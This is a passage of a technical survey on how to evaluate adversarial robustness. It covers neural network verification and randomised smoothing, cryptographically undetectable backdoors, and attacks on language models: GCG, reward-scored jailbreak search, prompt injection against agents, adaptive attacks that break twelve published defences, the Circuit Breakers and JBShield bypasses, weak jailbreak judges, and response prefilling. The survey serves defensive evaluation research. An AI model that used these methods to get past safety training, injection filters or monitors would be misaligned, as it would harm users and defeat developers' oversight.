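A linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence on x. It replaces the bent graph of each ReLU with a triangle that contains it. For h₁, the top edge of the triangle is a straight line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, the relaxation allows h₁ to be 0.75, although its real value is 0.5. The lowest possible m is now −0.15, which is closer to the true minimum but still doesn't prove that m stays positive.

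Branching completes the proof by splitting the problem at the bend in h₁. If x is at most 0, both neurons output 0 and m is 0.6. If x is at least 0, h₁ equals x exactly, and the relaxation gives a minimum of 0.1, at x = 0.5. Both results are positive, which proves that the model is right on the whole range without splitting h₂.

If the constant were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the minimum would be −0.1, and x = 0.5 would be an adversarial example. PGD would miss it from any starting point below 0, because the gradient of m is zero there.

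Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express the same choice with a switch a that can be only 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output h has to satisfy four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The conditions force h to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal z when a is 1. A standard optimisation program then searches over the settings of all the switches. If a may also take fractional values, the conditions describe the triangle again.

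*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier exact method based on constraint solving. A simple solver may have to consider 2ⁿ combinations for a network with n ReLUs, because each ReLU can be active or inactive. Reluplex reduces this work by starting from values that may violate some of the ReLUs and gradually repairing them. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs don't produce an answer. It proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, though one robustness proof for a single input took about four hours.

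Given enough time, exact methods find either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every image. A relaxation without branching is faster but may give neither. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best distance guaranteed by a relaxation was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### How close attacks come to the exact answer

Exact verification can measure an attack's error directly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues first did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), originally released as *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*. They used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, the C&W attack looked for the closest image that the network would assign to that class. Reluplex then searched for a closer one, narrowing the range until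 it had determined the smallest distance to within 0.001.

With distance measured by the largest pixel change, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. The closest adversarial examples were on average 11.6% nearer than those the attack had found. On an adversarially trained version of the network, it finished 81 searches, and the average gap was again 11.6%. An error of this size can change the result for images near the limit ε. If the attack's best example is 0.105 away and the closest one is 0.095 away, an evaluation at ε = 0.1 wrongly counts the image as robust.

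In many cases the gap was 30% or 40%, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. A small step towards the closest adversarial example let the attack find it, but random steps helped little. Relying on restarts alone is therefore risky, even for a tiny network.

The same study showed that adversarial training made the network more robust on average, rather than only helping it defeat current attacks. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, the average distance to the closest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, though the distance fell in seven of them.

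Tjeng and colleagues measured the gap as a share of test images. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. A range means the verifier ran out of time on some images. The networks were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on their worst-case loss, except where the table mentions adversarial training.

| Network | Limit | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
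| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, same design | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| MNIST, same design | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| MNIST, same design | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80% to 50.16% |
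| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40% to 22.71% |

The gap between PGD and the exact answer is 0.27 percentage points in the first row and 9.76 in the fourth. In the fourth row, 22.85% of the test images were classified correctly before the attack but had an adversarial example, and PGD failed to find one for 43% of these images. In the first row, it failed for 11%. Each row is a separately trained network, so the limit may not be the only cause of the difference.

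PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was near the original image, but succeeded much less often when it was almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues explain that as this distance approaches ε, the gradient leads to an adversarial example from a smaller share of starting points. They point out that someone could train a network so that most of its adversarial examples lie just within ε, which would make it look robust to PGD. The analysis used one random start per image, so restarts would probably eliminate some of the misses.

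Both studies are from 2017, and neither tested AutoAttack. Their exact results come from networks that were small or easy to verify, and those results don't show how large the gap would be on a defence that masks its gradients.

### What makes a network verifiable

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how long verification takes. Two of the MNIST networks each have 4,804 ReLUs, but the average time per image was 3.5 seconds for one and 136 seconds for the other, which was adversarially trained. Verification time depends more on how many ReLUs can be either on or off within the perturbation set, because only these need a switch. The faster network had about 121 of them per image and the slower one about 546. The residual CIFAR-10 network has 107,496 units, but fewer than 2,000 needed a switch, and the verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. This verifiability came with a large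 loss of accuracy, as the network classified just 27% of unaltered images correctly.

A low verified share can therefore reflect a weak verifier rather than a weak model. Tjeng and colleagues took a network with 69.2% verified accuracy and set the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. Verified accuracy rose to 81.7%, although the verifier also found adversarial examples for slightly more images. Most of the increase came from images on which the verifier no longer ran out of time, and the new proofs apply only to the altered network.

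More recent verifiers run on GPUs and combine relaxations with branching. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of twelve other tools. It passes linear bounds through the network, tightens them by gradient ascent and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written with an AI coding agent over two months. An intentionally simple entry that ran PGD and then a relaxation without branching came ninth.

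The competition's problems give an idea of what researchers now attempt, though a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool can verify it. The largest image classifier was VGG16, with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The two vision transformers had about 70,000, and the attacker could change each pixel value by only 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The vision transformer benchmark also excluded images that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts and images that a simple relaxation could verify easily, so the remaining problems are the kind that leave a gap between the two bounds.

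Even a finished proof depends on assumptions about arithmetic. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. Earlier verification competitions accepted adversarial examples that met the conditions within a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its limits exactly. An example whose output was off by up to 0.0001 still earned points but no longer refuted another tool's proof. Attacks remain useful because a single adversarial example inside a certified region would expose an error. Jung and Szyller looked for such examples in two certified defences.

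### Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from the original classifier f without analysing the network's neurons. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so each answer's share of the vote can also change only slightly, however irregular f is.

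If f returns the leading class on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, g's answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.32. The evaluator can't run f on every noisy copy, so they estimate a lower bound for p from a sample, and the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

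The certificate applies only to g, and f may have an adversarial example much closer to the image. An evaluator who attacks f and certifies g therefore can't combine the two figures into a range. The attack and the certificate also have to cover the same set of perturbations. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a radius of 0.32 covers only changes of up to about 1.47/255 per pixel value.

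### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Deciding whether some allowed input makes a ReLU network produce a given kind of output is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer every such question in time polynomial in the network's size.

Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

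1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − C)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, so it can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network can output n would therefore quickly solve these puzzles, which are among the hardest problems in NP.

The original proof had gaps, partly because a network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and showed that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. They also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, because the difficulty comes from choosing which ReLUs are on.

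The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues resolved every test image for several of their networks. The theorem also doesn't imply that attacks must fail, since finding an adversarial example may be easy even when proving that none exists is hard.

### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

A stronger obstacle arises when the person who trains the model is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change the model's answer on any input by slightly altering that input.

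The first uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. The theorem applies to any training procedure and assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if it can read the weights. If the original model was robust, every efficient attack will fail on the altered one, even though every input has an adversarial example. The search error is then almost as large as it can be. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the signature check is hidden, so someone who inspects the weights might notice it.

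The second result also hides the mechanism. It concerns networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, whose weights are random and fixed, and training changes only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs relies on a different hardness assumption.

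This limits verifiers too. Suppose an efficient verifier never certifies a vulnerable model, and its perturbation set includes the changes that activate the backdoor. Then it has only a negligible probability of certifying the honest networks, even if they are perfectly robust, because certifying them would distinguish them from the backdoored ones.

Both theorems require a trainer who plants the weaknesses, so neither shows that ordinary training produces them by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second construction can work when gradient descent trains the whole network, as is usual in practice. The theorems also don't weaken a certificate that a verifier has obtained, because a proof that no change within ε alters the answer rules out planted triggers within ε, whoever trained the model. Smoothing gives similar protection without detecting the backdoor, but a trainer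 who knows how much noise the user will add can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change.

The trainer also needs to control more than the training labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor installed only through labels can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. If training taught the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. This helps a defender who already has examples of the triggers reconstruct the rule, but it doesn't give an evaluator a way to find the first trigger.

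## Testing language models, where search is less reliable

In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. An assistant asked to summarise the email might then send the user's files to the attacker. Testers usually report the attack success rate per target, where a target is one harmful request or one injection task.

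### Why text is harder to search than pixels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GCG, the standard gradient-based attack, searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token strings. This is far fewer than the number of allowed versions of a CIFAR-10 picture, so the number of candidates is not the main obstacle.

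The main obstacle is that an attack can't change a token gradually. The gradient predicts fairly well how the loss will change when a pixel value moves from 120 to 121, but it may predict the effect of swapping one token for another badly. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to list promising swaps, then runs the model to see which works best. Its standard configuration tries 512 swaps at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 for one request. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG with this configuration succeeded on only 35% of requests to Llama 3 8B, a model with ordinary safety training and no added defence.

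In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that automated attacks on language models are too weak for researchers to use the check that an attack with no limit should always succeed. Attackers can already type anything into a chat model, yet automated attacks still fail without considerable manual work. Verifiers can't replace this check because they can't handle models of this size.

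### Where the three errors arise

For language models, the perturbation set is the set of prompts the attacker may submit. GCG only adds a string to the original request, so it can't find a rewording of that request however well it searches. Schwinn and colleagues cite simple rewordings of harmful requests, found by people rather than automated attacks, that got past most leading models. If an evaluator uses only GCG to test a chatbot whose users can write what they like, the result has a set error.

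The error in the loss comes from the target phrase. GCG maximises the probability that the response starts with a fixed, agreeable opening, not the probability that the full response is harmful. This works only if the model carries on in the same way. Geisler and colleagues show a case where GCG did well on its own objective, giving Gemma 1.1 7B a more than 60% chance of producing the opening, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly.

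Attacks on language models can still miss weaknesses, and scoring the answers adds a second source of error. Anyone can confirm that a classifier has mislabelled a panda, but deciding whether a long answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually leave it to another model, called a judge. If the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the measured success rate can be higher than the true one, which can't happen when every success is a confirmed error.

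### Scoring the response instead of a target phrase

Geisler and colleagues replace the target phrase with the goal itself. Their attack looks for the prompt x that maximises

E[harm(y)]

where y is a response that the model gives to x, harm(y) is a judge's score from 0 to 1, and E is the average over the model's possible responses. At each step the attack compares up to four responses. It makes those that score above the others more likely and the rest less likely. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the first response gets a weight of 0.8, which is its score minus the average of the other three, and the last gets −0.4 (leaving out a small constant that they add for stability).

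They compared the two objectives on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using GCG and a version of PGD for text. They left the other settings of each attack almost unchanged.

| Model | GCG, target phrase | GCG, scored responses | PGD, target phrase | PGD, scored responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
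| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The success rate rose in every case. In a further experiment on Llama 3 8B, the attack did much better than standard GCG even when it proposed swaps at random, as long as it used the scored responses to choose among them. This suggests that GCG's loss was a larger problem than its gradient search.

The GCG version used the same judge to guide the attack and to grade the result, so some of its gains may come from outputs that the judge wrongly counted as successes. That can't explain all of the gains, because the PGD version used a different judge for guidance and improved about as much on the two Gemma models. But both judges come from HarmBench and may make some of the same mistakes.

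All these figures also rest on one response per prompt, generated by always picking the most likely next token. In use, models usually choose tokens partly at random. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, a single sample will probably miss it, but 100 samples have a 99.4% chance of including at least one harmful answer. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) forced models to begin with each of their 100 most likely first tokens and sampled 100 continuations from each. For some prompts, none of the sampled continuations from the most likely first token were harmful, but at least half of those from another first token were. That token may be very unlikely in normal use, so Zhou and Wang also weight each first token by its probability when they estimate the actual risk.

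### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Designers often test language model defences with a static attack, such as a published collection of old jailbreaks, or with a generic attack such as GCG run with little compute. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded on more than 90% of targets for most of the defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

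| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
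| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text with a separate detector | 90% or more for each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | All cases |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

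They used four families of attack, all of which repeat the same loop of proposing a prompt, scoring it, selecting the best ones and updating the search:

- **Gradients.** They ran GCG against RPO only, and succeeded on 96% of requests. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three families.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training wrote attacks, saw the target's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds per session. Its weights were updated after groups of sessions.
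- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. Each search could use up to 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks also had different levels of access. GCG needs the model's parameters, while the reinforcement-learning attack used output probabilities and was given the methods section of the defence's paper. The evolutionary search had access to the detector's confidence as well as its verdict when attacking the filters. Nasr and colleagues set no strict limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

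The evolutionary search succeeded against MELON on 76% of tasks without any information about the defence, because some injections happened to work in the user's run but not in the second run. When the search was given a full description of MELON, its success rate rose to 95%.

The clearest comparison of static and adaptive testing uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks and encounters injected text designed to make it take some other action. Nasr and colleagues used 80 cases and attacked each combination of model and defence with both AgentDojo's fixed injection template and their own evolutionary search.

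| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

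The static attack template never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a useless defence tested on that model with the same template would also have shown a 0% attack success rate.

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections. Its designers had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the extra training lowered the static attack's success from 35% to 5%, but the search's success only from 100% to 96%. The model had mostly learned to resist the kind of injection in the template. (The agents in *Claudini* later succeeded on every case in a different test of Meta SecAlign.)

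### What the twelve results leave open

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. This is the right way to find out whether a claim is false, but readers can't use the success rates to rank the defences, because the benchmarks, models and attacks differ. For example, 98% is the success rate for eliciting harmful answers from a model with RPO, while 96% is the rate for hijacking an agent based on Meta SecAlign.

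Their attackers also got more feedback than most real attackers would get. A company can hide its detector's confidence score, limit queries and ban suspicious accounts. These measures might stop many attackers without making the model itself more robust. The 76% success rate against MELON is still high for an attack designed without knowledge of the defence.

A few combinations of defense and model resisted the search better. Spotlighting lowered the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop that chance would be unlikely to produce in 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. PIGuard resisted best with Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

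Nasr and colleagues also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a step. They did so because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such designs work only for some tasks and make the agent less useful. The results therefore don't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

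### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with the evolutionary search on 29 AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios.

This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario, while the search had one run. If a single run has a 20% chance of success on a hard scenario, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. These scores are rough, because participants varied their effort between scenarios. The search used a model from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

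The contest also shows why a report should state whether a success rate is per attempt or per target. Participants beat Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, but only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, a rate that could make the defence look almost perfect. The rate per attempt depends heavily on who takes part. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. The difference is probably due more to the submissions than to Spotlighting.

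For now, if a search fails to find a successful attack, that is only weak evidence that a person would fail too. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

### Circuit Breakers under three kinds of attack

Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the defence, tested it more broadly than most, including with an embedding attack. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. This attack changes those numbers directly, so gradient steps work much as they do on pixels. It succeeded on 15.7% of requests to a defended Mistral 7B and 9.6% of requests to a defended Llama 3 8B.

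These low figures were a warning sign, because an attack that can set the embeddings to any values should nearly always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three simple changes to the attack and did no tuning.

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Another optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
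| The same, with 20 responses checked per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes corrected a search that was very sensitive to its step size and had a poor starting point. The third checks the model's responses throughout the attack, much like the fix for silent success in image attacks, but it also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the outputs that the judge had called harmful and found one error, on a request where other responses had succeeded. They also found three harmful answers among 20 that the judge had called harmless, so they doubt that the judge inflated the result.

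The same attack also succeeded on every request to three models without Circuit Breakers, so its 100% success rate doesn't mean that the defence made models more vulnerable. Only someone with the model's weights can change embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler call this an unrealistically strong threat model for proprietary systems, but a useful sanity check. Attacking embeddings partly restores the test with no limit, which isn't available with text attacks.

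Attacks that use ordinary text are more realistic. Geisler and colleagues used strings of 20 tokens to attack Llama 3 8B defended with Circuit Breakers. Standard GCG, which optimizes for a target phrase, succeeded on 2% of requests, and a version that used scored responses succeeded on 23%. They also report 50%, but that figure isn't comparable with the 2% because it covers only requests on which they had already broken the undefended model, and the attack started from a harmful answer that model had given. Nasr and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning attack that could generate any text, and it reached 100% on HarmBench. An evaluator who had run only standard GCG would have concluded that Circuit Breakers stops nearly all attacks.

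### JBShield and a replacement that has held so far

JBShield looks for two signals in a model's internal activations, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its designers reported that even an attack they had adapted to JBShield had a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found no public code for that attack and no detailed description of its loss, so it isn't clear why the attack failed.

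They built three attacks on top of GCG. The first only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and JBShield caught almost all of its prompts. The second only lowered the detector's signals. The third did both, and succeeded 53.4% of the time in its best main run. It succeeded 30.7% of the time against the full version of JBShield, which also adjusts the model's activations to steer it towards a safe answer. With other sets of calibration examples, these rates reached 64.1% and 38.0%.

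These percentages count only the requests for which the search produced a candidate. The combined attack's 53.4% is 47 successes out of 88 candidates, and the detector-only attack's 50% is 47 out of 94. Each attack therefore succeeded on 47 of 100 requests, so the combined attack was no better per request, although Derya and Sunar present it as the strongest. Both results are far above the claimed 0%.

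Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement, RTV. It measures how strongly a prompt activates the model's tendency to refuse, at three layers and five token positions. It flags a prompt if these 15 measurements look unlike those of both ordinary harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from their attacks on JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, and the better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests.

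The 7% is provisional for several reasons. The attack used an average of 514 of its 600 allowed steps, so most runs ran out of steps, and Derya and Sunar don't report a longer attack. RTV also caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an existing attack that uses a language model to write fluent jailbreaks, and Derya and Sunar did not adapt PAIR to the defence. They tested one model, and nobody else has yet published an attack on RTV.

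The loss may also be faulty. Derya and Sunar say one of its terms pulls the prompt towards the harmless group. But as printed, the term gets smaller as the prompt moves away from that group, so minimising it would make the prompt easier to detect. This may be a misprint, since the sign in another of their formulas contradicts their results. They plan to release the code, which should show whether it is.

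### When the judge is wrong

A judge can flag harmless answers or miss harmful ones. Its precision is the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers, about 45% of which were harmful according to the people. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the success rate that each judge would have reported.

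| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a prompt | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a prompt | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

An evaluator who used the smallest model as the judge would have reported a 3% success rate for attacks that succeeded 45% of the time. Like a weak search, a judge that misses harm makes the model look safer than it is. Gao used small models as prompted judges and did not tune the prompt, so larger models may do much better.

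Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the HarmBench classifier on these answers, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are. The classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If only 5% of a well-defended model's answers were harmful, the classifier would flag about 20% of all answers, and only a quarter of those would be harmful. Evaluators therefore need to measure precision on answers from their own test.

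False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. If an attack samples 1,000 answers to a request and counts any flag as a success, it has a 63% chance of recording a success even if every answer is harmless. With 10,000 samples, a false success is almost certain.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful after attacks on four models. People considered only 22% of them harmful. On Gemma 3 1B, an attack called Best-of-N, which may sample up to 10,000 answers per request, had the highest success rate before the study corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The correction may go too far for such attacks, because they often produce several flagged answers to the same request. If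 each flagged answer independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, ten of them include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time.

The study then tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and found that they did little better than chance. Its title exaggerates what this means for a whole evaluation. One judge had already flagged every answer in the set as harmful, correctly or not, so the set lacked the clear refusals that make up most of a normal test. The judges' poor accuracy is still a serious problem, because attack success rates depend on these flagged answers. Combining judges helped little, since nearly all of them made the same mistake on some requests.

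Attacks that optimise a score can exploit flaws in it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their reinforcement-learning attacker found a way to score highly that gave no information about the defence. Because of this risk, they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Prompt injection is easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email, but the contest organisers still needed people to rule on some disputed submissions.

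### Should researchers simplify the test first?

Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers are trying to measure too much at once. In a typical test, researchers collect many kinds of harmful request, optimise a stand-in for harm and have a judge grade the answers. Each step adds errors and settings, so two studies of the same defence may disagree for reasons unrelated to robustness. Some benchmarks count copyright violations as safety failures, although some developers never trained their models to avoid such violations.

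One proposal is to work on smaller problems with goals that are easy to check. An evaluator could test whether an attack can make a model use a slur, which a program can detect without a judge. Another option is to train a model to hide a key unless it receives a particular secret input. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists, as in the binarization test for image classifiers.

Schwinn and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that attacks on language models are weak mainly because their optimisation algorithms are poor. Later results from Geisler and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers, suggest that the choice of loss matters at least as much as the algorithm. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest comparing attacks by how probable each makes a fixed target response. This would show which algorithm searches best, but the winning attack could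 still elicit few harmful answers.

They also predicted in early 2025 that outsiders would rarely break published language model defences, although they had broken image defences, because doing so would take too many resources. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language model defences within the year. But their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the worry that most academics lack the resources may still be justified.

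Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tests may not reflect real threats. A deployed system has filters and monitoring around the model, and an attacker can look for a gap between them. The rewordings that got past most leading models came from people who studied the real task, and a test with a hidden key would probably not have revealed those rewordings.

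## Reporting how much effort the attack spent

Two models can both have a 40% attack success rate even though the attacker tried each request once on the first and 1,000 times on the second. The second model is much harder to break. A success rate, even one of zero, therefore means little without the attack budget, which is the effort the attack could spend.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

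1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts succeed with probability 63%.

Suppose 300 attempts have all failed. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 1%. (The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts.) But at a 1% rate, at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed with probability 99.996%, so a model that withstood 300 attempts could still be almost certain to fail within 1,000.

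This arithmetic assumes the attempts are independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 300 times amounts to one attempt. If the attack learns from its failures, later attempts are more likely to succeed than early ones.

It also assumes that every target is equally difficult, which is often badly wrong. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to several models without any jailbreak technique. The table shows how many requests produced a harmful answer at least once within each budget.

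| Model | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 83 | 94 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56 | 63 | 67 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

On Vicuna, an older model, repetition alone was enough to break nearly everything. On GPT-4o, five attempts broke 7 requests. If all 100 were equally difficult, that would mean a rate of about 1.4% per attempt, and 80 attempts would break about 69 of them. They broke 11. A few requests were easy and most resisted every attempt, so an evaluator who wants to know what 80 attempts achieve has to make 80 attempts. (Some of the increase may also come from the automated judge, which gets more chances to raise a false alarm.)

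Differences in difficulty between requests can also hide weaknesses. If an evaluator makes three attempts on each of 100 requests and all 300 fail, the 1% limit on the success rate applies only to the average across requests. Even if attempts on one request succeed half the time, all three could still fail, with a probability of one in eight.

The limit also covers only the attack that the evaluator ran. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer for it, using the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests, a weakness that no number of direct requests would have revealed.

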